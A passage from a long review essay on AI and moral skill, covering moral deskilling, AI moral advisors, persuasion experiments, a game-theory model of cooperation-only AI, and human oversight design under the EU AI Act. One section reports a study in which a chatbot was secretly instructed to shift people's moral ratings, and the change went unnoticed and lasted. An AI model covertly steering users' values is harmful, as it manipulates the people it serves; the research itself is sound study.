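The results from medicine and programming probably apply best to noticing, because there is often something definite to find, such as the funeral that the caseworker learns about if she asks about the £900. The results are less useful for weighing, because two experienced caseworkers might disagree about whether to stop a family's payments during an investigation, and no laboratory test could show which was right. People can still weigh things well or badly without a single right answer. A caseworker who never considers that the family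 has a baby has weighed the case badly, whatever she decides. The results are least useful for acting, because neither study measured whether people would do something uncomfortable, such as argue with a supervisor.

A change in someone's moral judgements doesn't show that she has lost skill. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of decisions about kidney allocation, found that people's moral judgements depend partly on how researchers elicit them, and that people learn and deliberate as they go. AI could also change a caseworker's moral judgements without making her worse at moral reasoning.

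### What a direct test would need

Researchers have hardly measured moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* covers 584 empirical papers, but only 21 deal with recent AI tools, and these rely heavily on self-reports. Besides mostly conceptual work on moral deskilling, it mentions one classroom study, which found a modest effect but did not randomly assign students. The lack of measurements is striking because the review looked only for harmful effects. The long-term studies it describes mostly follow young children's screen use and measure outcomes such as language, attention and school results, and none tracks moral judgement.

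Asking people whether they have lost skill is a poor way to find out. In an American survey reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Some may stay in practice because they are worried, and people who no longer notice what they are missing won't report a loss.

The Australian National University researchers thought AI was too new and powerful for them to wait for a long-term study, so they proposed short experiments. For example, people could make the moral decisions in a task themselves, share them with a machine or leave them to it, and then get a chance to cheat on something else. This could reveal a brief change in honesty, but it would measure skill poorly, because people who cheat usually know that it's wrong.

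To measure skill, researchers would have to follow experienced caseworkers and recruits separately and randomly assign some of each to work without AI. These invented figures show the share of morally important details that each group might spot when reviewing test files without AI.

| Group | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, without AI | 80% | 80% |
| Experienced, with AI | 80% | 70% |
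| Recruits, without AI | 40% | 75% |
| Recruits, with AI | 40% | 55% |

The experienced caseworkers with AI got worse, which would be easy to see. The recruits with AI improved by 15 points, so a researcher who followed only them might conclude that the system was good training. But the recruits without AI improved by 35 points. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group of this kind, so it can't show whether its less experienced doctors would have improved more without AI.

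Each part of moral skill would need its own test. To test whether people notice moral problems, researchers could give them a file that contains one, without any warning, and ask what else they would want to know. Researchers could then repeat the test with a similar file and a warning that something was wrong. If people found the problem only when warned, that would suggest they lacked vigilance rather than skill.

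To test weighing, researchers could give people pairs of case files that differ in one detail. A new baby should affect how a caseworker thinks about stopping payments, but a foreign-sounding surname shouldn't. Researchers could check whether people respond to the right details without having to agree on the correct decision in every case themselves. They could also ask people for their reasons and have others rate those reasons without knowing who had used AI.

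Testing the ability to act would probably require role-play. One actor could play a frightened claimant on the phone, and another a supervisor who wants the suspension to stand. Since motivation would affect the results, researchers should ask everyone to handle the conversation as well as they can. The test would then measure ability, without showing what people would normally make the effort to do.

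The same study could test Hovd's objections. Researchers could add moral problems unrelated to benefits, such as a dispute between neighbours. If people who had worked with AI did worse only on the benefits files, their general moral ability would have survived, as he expects. To see whether institutions lose skill, researchers could send invented wrongful suspensions through whole offices and record whether anyone stopped them and whether the office then changed the rule that caused them. An office's result might depend on its appeals team and on whether anyone listens to its caseworkers, as well as on how skilled those caseworkers are.

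## Can AI strengthen moral conduct, and would the gain last?

Vallor thought technology could build moral skill as well as weaken it, and several philosophers have proposed software to help people make better moral decisions. Most of these proposals describe an adviser that a person consults before deciding for herself. Economists have also modelled AI that improves conduct more directly, by preventing the user from taking advantage of anyone.

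### An adviser that applies the user's values

People often fall short of their own standards, as Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) point out in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. Somebody who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. People also judge by gut feeling when short of time, and sometimes they don't do what they know they should.

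The adviser they propose would start by learning the user's values. The user could pick them from a list, answer questions about example cases, or choose a version set up by experts, such as one for Catholics who aren't sure what their faith requires in practice. The software would then gather the facts, apply those values and recommend an option, perhaps with a ranking of the alternatives. A few built-in limits would stop it from recommending theft or killing.

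Suppose the caseworker tells the adviser that she wants to prevent fraud, but not if a child might go hungry. When the £900 deposit comes up, the software finds that the household includes a baby and recommends that payments continue while she investigates. By her own standards, she has made a better decision than she might have alone at the end of a long day.

Giubilini and Savulescu think the adviser could also make people more thoughtful, because it would sometimes recommend things they find hard to accept. In their example, someone who believes in doing the most good overall learns that his principles require him to give most of his income to charity. He might give more, or decide that his principles are too demanding. Philosophers call this a search for *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

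### An adviser that asks for reasons

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubt that such an adviser would teach its users much. The user only has to accept or reject a recommendation, which she can do without understanding how it follows from her values. If the software stopped working, her decisions might be hardly better than before she had it. The software also treats her values as settled. People seldom revise their values, and they may be even less likely to when their decisions come from a machine they consider reliable.

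Their alternative is a *Socratic* assistant, named after the Greek philosopher who questioned people's beliefs instead of supplying answers. The user makes an initial decision, the assistant tests her reasons, and she then makes the final decision. Suppose the caseworker decides to stop the payments because the deposit shows undeclared work. The assistant could tell her how often deposits of that size turn out to be wages, ask whether a loan counts as income, or point out that she let a similar deposit pass last week. It could also summarise the arguments about penalising people before there is proof, and warn her that she hasn't eaten for nine hours.

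Lara and Deckers hope this would prevent moral deskilling, because the user would keep doing the work that builds the skill. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) defend the same idea in *Rage against the authority machines*. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, her belief depends on his reliability, but if he points at the window, she can see the rain for herself. Landes and his co-authors argue that people who do the right thing only because an adviser said so haven't improved morally, and will go back to their old ways when the adviser is gone.

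But the less skill a user has, the harder it is to help her by asking questions alone. Rain is easy to see, but the new recruit in the benefits office could look at the £900 and have no idea what to wonder about. A general question such as "What else might explain this?" could leave her stuck, while "Could a relative have lent her the money?" practically gives her the answer.

The assistant also can't be as neutral as Lara and Deckers want. It would press people to be consistent, yet they argue in the same paper that someone who rejects consistency makes no logical error, and that a computer would value consistency only if somebody programmed it to. Few people would object to valuing consistency, but the choice of questions can also bias the assistant. For example, an agency could buy one that always asked about fraud but never about rent.

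The Socratic assistant's questions also take time to answer, and Giubilini and Savulescu had in mind people who are short of time. A caseworker with forty files to review can't have a philosophical conversation about each one, so the assistant may work better as training. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) separate help given in advance from help given on the spot, which allows for this use.

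They also separate three things a person might want to get better at: acting on what she already believes, applying her values correctly to particular cases, and finding out whether those values are mistaken. An adviser that gives verdicts mainly helps people apply their values, while a Socratic one could also help them question those values. Neither would be much help to a caseworker who knows she should ring a claimant but goes home instead.

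### Objections from psychology

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore, Vallor and colleagues (2022) argue that the adviser proposed by Giubilini and Savulescu doesn't suit the way people's minds work. It needs each user to enter a stable set of values, but people's values shift with time and circumstances. Someone might set up her adviser and later see a video like the one of George Floyd's murder, which changes how much racial justice matters to her. Until she updated the settings, its advice would be based on values she no longer held. Liu and colleagues doubt that people could ever list their "true" values, because people partly work out what they value as each situation arises.

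A moral message can strengthen people's motives, as the publicity before Ireland's bag tax may have done. And a caseworker who already cares about claimants may only need to know that the deposit was a loan. So the second objection, that advice gives nobody a reason to follow it, seems too strong.

Their most interesting objection is that people would judge the advice with the same biases the adviser was supposed to correct. People tend to accept claims that suit their politics and look for flaws in the rest. If they treat moral advice the same way, they will follow only the advice they like, and the adviser will amount to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". Software that learned from its users' reactions might eventually recommend only what they already wanted to do.

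Liu and colleagues find the Socratic assistant more promising. It doesn't need a list of values in advance, so the objection about unstable values hardly applies. But people can be as biased when answering a question as when weighing a recommendation. The software is also always available, whereas a good human mentor eventually steps back so the learner can manage alone.

In recent experiments, advice against a person's existing view often had a clear effect, whereas the objection about cheerleading implies that such advice should have little effect.

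### What a short conversation can change

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report one of these experiments in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with one chatbot and four with another.

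The researchers had secretly instructed the first chatbot to change people's minds. It argued for a more lenient view if someone had rated an act above 5, and for a stricter one if the rating was below 5. The second chatbot discussed only subjects unrelated to morality. Participants rated the acts again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
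|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

People moved in the direction the chatbot pushed them, and the change lasted at least two weeks. The shifts were larger by then, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

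Some of this movement might have happened without any persuasion. Extreme ratings are partly accidental, so when people rate the same thing twice, high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. The chatbot always pushed in those directions. The control condition can't rule this out, because the acts in it started with ratings near the middle of the scale, which would tend to shift less on their own. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. A better test would have the chatbot push some high ratings higher and some low ones lower.

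Another limit is that, two weeks later, the chatbot had no overall effect on how severely participants thought each wrongdoer should be punished. Someone who now sees nepotism as slightly less wrong, but would punish it as severely as before, may not behave any differently at work.

Because the other chatbot avoided moral subjects, the experiment can't show whether a human would have been equally persuasive. Two other projects made that comparison. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, 165 people in Russia answered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered alone. A second group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, four before the participant and two after. Two more groups heard a robotic voice that they took for an AI. One of these groups heard only its answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning.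 On 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers scripted answers that went against common moral norms.

The voice that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and clearly more than the voice that gave none. People who heard no reasons tended to dismiss the AI, and one called it a "soulless machine". These results warrant some caution because the paper's measure of conformity is hard to follow. The reference answers come from the people who answered alone, yet the paper counts closeness to those answers as a sign of conformity.

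Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people were only going along with the others. Among people who heard the AI's reasons, the figure was under 3%. The researchers conclude that the AI changed people's real opinions. People also had less reason to pretend in front of a machine. That could explain why their spoken and written answers matched, but not why they agreed with the AI more when it gave reasons. The researchers did not check whether the agreement lasted beyond the session.

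In the four studies of his dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) found that AI and human advice were equally influential. When participants received conflicting advice from both at once, they showed no general preference for the human advice. In the last study, participants decided before receiving any advice, and many changed their decision when the advice contradicted it.

Whether the advice was altruistic or selfish mattered more than its source. In everyday dilemmas, people followed altruistic advice more often than selfish advice. Those who first chose the selfish option often switched after altruistic advice, while few people switched the other way. A weaker form of Liu and colleagues' objection therefore still holds. People accept advice that contradicts them, but less readily when following it would make them look bad.

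This is encouraging, but the dilemmas were imaginary, so people gave up nothing by choosing the generous answer. In the large experiment that Köbis and colleagues cited, where money was at stake, AI advice and human advice both made people more willing to break ethical rules for profit.

### Changed opinions and better reasoning

Wolff thinks people used the advice as a shortcut that spared them the effort of weighing a hard choice, and he doesn't think it improved their reasoning. His evidence is that advice made difficult dilemmas feel easier and that longer justifications didn't reliably persuade more people.

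The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The detailed advice that was less persuasive also recommended harming one person to save others, so people may have disliked the recommendation rather than its length. In the last study, people were more likely to change their minds when they found the advice helpful, but they might have found it helpful because it saved them effort or because it included a point they had overlooked.

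The other two experiments give even less reason to think that anyone reasoned better. In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot's side depended on the participant's initial rating, regardless of the merits of the case. If the same person had started with a rating of 3 instead of 8, it would have argued the opposite. In the Russian experiment, the researchers picked answers that most people would consider wrong.

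Suppose the caseworker talks to a chatbot about stopping payments before an investigation, and her rating of how wrong the practice is rises from 4 to 7. She may have thought about the rent for the first time, or the chatbot may just have sounded confident. To find out which, researchers could give her a case the conversation never touched, such as a student with an unexplained transfer from abroad, and see what she asks. They could also have a chatbot argue for a bad conclusion. She should be harder to convince if she has learned to reason better, but her rating will shift again if she is merely easy to persuade.

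None of these experiments compared an adviser that gives verdicts with one that asks questions, which is the comparison needed to test Lara and Deckers's argument. As an invented example, if people judge 60% of test cases well by their own standards, a verdict-giving adviser might raise that to 85% until they lose it and fall back to 60%, whereas a Socratic assistant might raise it to only 70%, but with a gain that lasts after the assistant is gone. If the real figures were similar, the better choice would depend on the job. A shopper who always has her phone with her would do better with the verdicts, but an overseer might need the Socratic assistant, because her job is to notice when a machine is wrong.

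### An AI that can only cooperate

An AI that acts for its user, rather than only giving advice, could rule out bad behaviour. Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu study the long-run effects of such a system in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model, randomly paired strangers interact once. Each acts through either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and both see the other's choice of AI before anyone acts.

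| | The other person cooperates | The other person defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Selfish people defect whenever they can. Conditional cooperators get an extra satisfaction of b = 3 from mutual cooperation, so it is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by defecting against a cooperator.

Without any AI, a conditional cooperator has to guess what the other person will do. If she thinks the chance of cooperation is q, she expects 6q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when q is 1/2 or more. In general, the threshold is

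κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S) = 1 / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2

If only 40% of people are conditional cooperators, everyone therefore defects and gets 1.

Now suppose the moral AI becomes available and one conditional cooperator considers using it when nobody else uses it. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators in the population.

- If she meets another conditional cooperator, that person can see that she is bound to cooperate and so cooperates too. She gets 6 instead of the 1 she would have got when both defected, a gain of R + b − P = 5.
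- If she meets a selfish person, she gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of P − S = 1.

On average she gains 5x − (1 − x), which is positive when x is above 1/6. That is the adoption cutoff:

(P − S) / (R + b − S) = 1 / (3 + 3 − 0) = 1/6

So between 1/6 and 1/2, cooperation is possible only with the moral AI. The AI lets these people prove that they will cooperate, but it doesn't change what they want.

Not all conditional cooperators will use the moral AI. Those with an unconstrained AI already cooperate with anyone who has the moral one, so the moral AI helps its user only when she meets another conditional cooperator who hasn't adopted it. As more people adopt it, such meetings become rarer, while selfish people remain just as common. If x is the share of conditional cooperators in the population and m is the share of them who use the moral AI, its advantage is 5x(1 − m) − (1 − x). When x is 40%,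 the advantage reaches zero at an m of 70%, so adoption settles there.

Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns more money becomes more common over time. The earnings exclude the extra satisfaction because it doesn't affect which type spreads. Their formulas give the following figures as the share of conditional cooperators falls.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Share of all choices that are cooperative | Average earnings of conditional cooperators | Average earnings of selfish people |
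|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 31% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 18% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, almost a third of choices are cooperative and both groups earn more than they did before the moral AI arrived, when nobody cooperated and everyone earned 1. But selfish people gain the most, because they can earn 5 against anyone whose AI cannot defect, so their share of the population grows. The conditional cooperators' share falls until it reaches 1/6, when nobody wants the moral AI any more. People then behave exactly as they did before it arrived, but fewer than half as many conditional cooperators are left.

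Conditional cooperators could become less common without AI too. If they made up 60% of the population and cooperated, selfish people would exploit them and become more common. But once conditional cooperators' share fell below half, they would stop cooperating, and with nobody to exploit, selfish people would lose their advantage. The moral AI removes that protection because it keeps cooperation going until conditional cooperators' share falls to 1/6.

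The result also holds when the AI is imperfect. If people can identify their partner's AI only 80% of the time, the moral AI is less useful and the decline stops earlier, at about 21%. If the moral AI's restriction fails 10% of the time, the decline goes slightly further, to about 15.5%. Occasional failures make the moral AI more attractive because its user still looks trustworthy but can sometimes defend herself against a selfish partner.

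### Refusing to deal

The selfish people in this model profit because nobody can turn them down. Ao and Wu therefore consider what happens if either person can refuse a deal after seeing the other's AI. Suppose both people end up with 0.5 each if either refuses.

One possible outcome is that everybody uses the moral AI and refuses to partner with anyone who doesn't. A selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would find no partners and get 0.5 instead of 3, so selfish people use the moral AI too. Both types earn 3, and conditional cooperators stop declining.

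But people might not use their right to refuse. In the population with 40% conditional cooperators, one in six of the people with an unconstrained AI is a conditional cooperator who would cooperate with a user of the moral AI. The moral AI's user therefore has a one-in-six chance of getting 6, or 1 on average. This is more than the 0.5 she would get by refusing, so she takes the risk, and selfish people go on exploiting her.

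Refusing can leave conditional cooperators worse off. Suppose they make up only 10% of the population, and all of them use the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone else. They rarely find a partner and earn 0.75 on average, while selfish people deal with one another and earn 0.95. Under this outcome, the decline can continue below 1/6.

So the right to refuse protects conditional cooperators only if people expect enough others to use it that even selfish people choose the moral AI. A trading platform could create that expectation by admitting only AI agents that can't defect. This rule would bind both sides of every deal, whereas the original model binds only the person who chose the moral AI.

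### Do the assumptions hold?

The decline in this model comes entirely from a change in the mix of people. Ao and Wu say they are not describing an erosion of any one person's moral preferences. Their result is theoretical, and they offer no data on whether real populations change this way.

The weakest assumption in Ao and Wu's model is probably that preferences spread when they bring higher payoffs. This is plausible for companies, since profitable ones grow and others close, but people also get their values from parents, friends and whatever seems normal around them. In Hwang and Bowles's model of learning, payments made generosity look rarer than it was. The moral AI could have the opposite effect, because in the basic version of Ao and Wu's model only conditional cooperators choose it, so using it shows others that someone is a conditional cooperator. If people copy what seems common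 rather than what earns the most, the moral AI might increase the number of conditional cooperators.

The model also leaves out reputation. Its strangers meet only once, but a business that cheated its partners would soon have trouble finding new ones. The model also doesn't include people who pay to fine others, as players did in the experiments with a common pool. When 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, selfish people earn 0.81 more per encounter. Fines averaging more than that per encounter would remove their advantage, provided conditional cooperators didn't pay too much to impose them.

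A more practical problem is how people would know that the other side's AI can't defect. Ao and Wu describe a protocol that already has AI agents present a card listing their provider and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify any limits on what the agent will do. If anyone could falsely claim to use a moral AI, people would soon stop trusting the claim.

Finally, the model keeps the satisfaction of cooperating, b, fixed at 3, but using a moral AI might change it. People could come to enjoy cooperation more as they got used to it, or stop thinking of it as something they do themselves. In this model, a stronger motive would make conditional cooperators even rarer. If b were 6, the adoption cutoff would fall to 1/9, because they would tolerate more exploitation for the sake of the cooperation they value, and so would keep using the moral AI for longer.

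## How should oversight be designed so that people keep exercising judgement?

Even the best Socratic assistant would be little use to a caseworker whose supervisor ignored every flag she dismissed. An agency needs to know what the job requires before choosing tools for her. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and propose four conditions for effective oversight.

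- *Causal power*: the overseer can really change what happens.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough to see that something is going wrong and what would stop it.
- *Self-control*: she can keep her attention on the work and carry out what she decides.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to prevent harm.

An overseer needs power, knowledge, self-control and good intentions, and can't make up for lacking one with the others. A caseworker may care, pay attention and recognise a funeral loan, but her judgement has no effect if the "dismiss" button doesn't keep the payments going. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. They also imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

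Three of the conditions match things the caseworker could lose. Moral skill is part of epistemic access, vigilance depends on self-control, and moral motivation supplies fitting intentions. Only the agency can give her causal power, so training can't replace it. Feeling responsible isn't one of the conditions. On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, whether or not she feels responsible. But someone who doesn't feel responsible may not use the power she has.

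### Taking the blame for a machine

A nominal overseer, who can't really check or change decisions, can still be useful to the agency because her signature gives everyone somebody to blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) introduced the term for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

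Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout, and courts have upheld this.

Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use the system.

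The officers could have investigated further before arresting anyone, so they may have deserved some blame, but blaming them also drew attention away from the people who could have stopped using the system. An agency could look for this problem in advance by asking what an overseer could realistically do about an error. With forty files in a seven-hour day, the caseworker has about ten minutes for each, which may not be long enough to reach the claimant by phone.

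### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, law enforcement and public benefits. Companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
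- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Sterz and colleagues find that these rules address causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but contain little about fitting intentions. They also point out that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. The caseworker might know exactly how the system scores deposits but not that its bank data leaves out the sender's name.

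The rule about over-reliance is meant to make people aware of it, but awareness probably isn't enough. Green cites research in which people kept deferring to automated systems after training, and even after explicit instructions to check them. A warning on the caseworker's login screen might make her more aware of the problem but no less likely to skim.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing it came into force six days earlier, according to the National Law Review. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

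A system already in use when the high-risk rules take effect will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefits office in Warsaw that installed a fraud system today could run it for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applied.

### Leaving the human a real decision

An agency that wants overseers to keep feeling responsible should leave them at least two real choices. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, participants felt less responsible only when a single action was left, so designers can probably remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible for the outcome. There is no sign, though, that two choices lead to better decisions than six.

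Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer could help people stay vigilant and keep their skills. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees that a program has rated a defendant likely to reoffend. The judge anchors on the score and then notices mainly the evidence that fits it. A caseworker who reads the file before seeing the AI's answer has to wonder about the £900 for herself.

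Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision first. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case for a while partly counters anchoring, though people like the system less. Both findings are about performance during a task, so they don't show whether either practice preserves people's skill over the years.

The software would have to record the caseworker's first judgement before revealing the AI's answer. Otherwise people could claim to work alone while copying the machine, as some participants did in the experiment with distorted images. Judging first also takes time, since the caseworker has to do the whole job on each of those files.

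Krügel and colleagues go further and suggest that the human decide and the machine object. The caseworker would practise judging whole cases, and nothing would happen to a claimant unless the caseworker chose it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that an AI should be assertive enough to challenge a human error but still accept a valid override. The main evidence for this option comes from participants who, unlike the caseworker, profited from the machine's bad decisions. Constant objections could also teach her to make whichever decision she expects the system to accept, especially if her manager counts disagreements.

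### Instructions, practice and workload

Oversight should also cover the manager who sets the system's goal. Requiring explicit rules is among the best-supported options, because it kept far more people honest than the profit dial did in Köbis and colleagues' randomised die-roll experiment. An agency could require managers to write and sign rules such as "Don't stop payments over a single deposit until someone has asked the claimant about it." Some managers would still write bad rules, but a court or a journalist could read them.

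*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving people some tasks that the AI could do, so that they keep their skills. Nobody seems to have tested this on moral decisions, and it may not be enough, because the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy research were still doing some procedures without AI when their unaided detection rate fell. Regular unaided cases may therefore be more useful for detecting a decline in skill than for preventing one.

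Limits on caseload help an overseer stay vigilant. They also give her time to investigate, without which she can't use her power or knowledge. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the idea of a *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise properly, and asks how many AI agents a person can oversee before fatigue causes too many errors. It suggests letting low-risk, fairly certain cases through and slowing the overseer down on the rest, for example by making her write a justification.

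That is a proposal rather than a finding. It would also hide the AI's confident mistakes from the overseer. Having the overseer check a small random sample of the cases the AI lets through would help.

An overseer who has to explain her decisions may pay more attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can backfire. If she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may accept output she thinks is wrong. Green mentions existing schemes that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and says researchers should evaluate them. A fairer rule would ask for a short reason either way, and have colleagues review how she reached a decision rather than whether she agreed with the machine. The case for this rule rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. In the experiment on being watched by a human-resources evaluator, workers relied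 less on AI, but not necessarily more wisely.

### Bonuses, monitoring and penalties for overseers

A bonus for overseers is hard to design because the agency has to decide what to count. If it pays for dismissed flags, it also rewards caseworkers for clearing fraudulent claims. The agency could plant test files with known answers and pay for accuracy on those, but the bonuses in the fact-checking and image experiments increased effort without clearly improving accuracy. The money would probably be better spent on giving caseworkers more time and better information.

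Crowding out is a bigger risk if the agency pays her a small bonus for each call she makes after hours. Ordinary overtime pay for everyone might be safer, because it makes the call part of the job and implies nothing about her motives. No experiment has compared the two.

Monitoring can set off control aversion, and it may discourage the most motivated workers most. Suppose the agency requires caseworkers to spend at least twenty minutes on each file. It could bind itself too, by promising never to send a caseworker more files than she can read at that pace, since a minimum that bound both sides did not discourage players in a version of Falk and Kosfeld's game. It could also let the caseworkers vote on the rule, which helped in Tyran and Feld's experiment. Both results come from games between students, so an office should try these measures on a small scale first.

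Penalties tend to push people towards whichever mistake is punished less. If the agency fined the caseworker for every wrongful suspension, she could protect herself by dismissing every flag. If it fined her for missed fraud, she could let every suspension stand. Complaints from claimants may work better than threats from above, as reports from citizens did in Serra's bribery experiment. Most wrongful suspensions don't involve corruption, but complaints would also help the caseworker discover mistakes she might otherwise miss.

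### Three months of checking a chatbot

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied how far a better interface could improve a real oversight job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

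One of the researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings. The team also ran workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. In the first workshop, the tutors described the work as repetitive and said they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In week nine, the researchers made six changes. They used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, the only time they did so. The new interface also let tutors filter conversations, save some for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive feedback on their own comments.

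The tutors liked the filter and the sharing best. Seven of the eight gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers understanding the AI, their own role and how well they were doing. But they still doubted that their comments mattered. Although they praised the new sense of community, all but one rated the work as equally or less connected to other people than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing conversations may have made the tutors notice how little contact the task involved.

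The study had eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks of the new interface, so it can't show how well these changes would work elsewhere. It also didn't test whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, and overseers could enjoy their job more without getting better at it.

Its most useful finding is that the interface couldn't make up for the lack of an exact standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor realised they had criticised two conversations for opposite reasons. Faas and colleagues argue that whoever is in charge has to set the standard. In a benefits office, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before payments stop, or each caseworker will apply their own rule.

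Some tutors also enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. The researchers see a risk in designing oversight to encourage this, because overseers need judgement that is at least partly independent of the system. The recruit in the benefits office has the same problem if most of what she knows about fraud comes from the software she is checking.

### Practising moral judgement together

*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* describes a method that staff could use to discuss such standards. The researchers tried it in 2024 with 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, 20 people at an AI ethics workshop in Germany and 15 students at a German university. The company session took half a day, and the others took 90 minutes.

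Participants first read about an AI application. For the employees, this was a chatbot their own company was developing to answer questions about internal documents. Each person wrote recommendations alone and chose the most important. They then sat in a circle and read their choices aloud without explaining them, while the others took notes. Next, each person picked a recommendation someone else had made. At the company, small groups also discussed and ranked the recommendations.

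Only the employees filled in a questionnaire. On average, they rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection, and the company used the results in developing the chatbot. They also wrote about the chatbot's risks with some feeling, whereas people at the ethics workshop tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop". An exercise for caseworkers should therefore probably use files from their own office.

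Group discussion may also hide minority concerns. One student would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group focused on shared worries such as privacy.

The paper reports better moral reasoning, but the evidence is weak. The researchers ran the sessions themselves, had no comparison group and didn't test anyone's judgement before and after. They also didn't check whether anyone became a better overseer. The exercise is cheap to run, though, and a benefits office could test caseworkers' judgement with paired case files before the exercise and a few months after it.

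### Should the agency remove the human instead?

Green doubts that improving the overseer's job goes far enough. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms, and found two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't do what the policies require, since they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The policies are also reassuring, which helps agencies justify systems that the public might otherwise reject.

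His clearest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, as long as they also used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that judges have no reason to see a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence. If the score can change sentences, he argues, the court should have asked whether the program was good enough instead of relying on judges to correct it.

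Better design may not solve this. Agencies often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Even a perfect overseer could do harm by making an unjust system look respectable. Green thinks police facial recognition is such a system and would ban it no matter how accurate it became.

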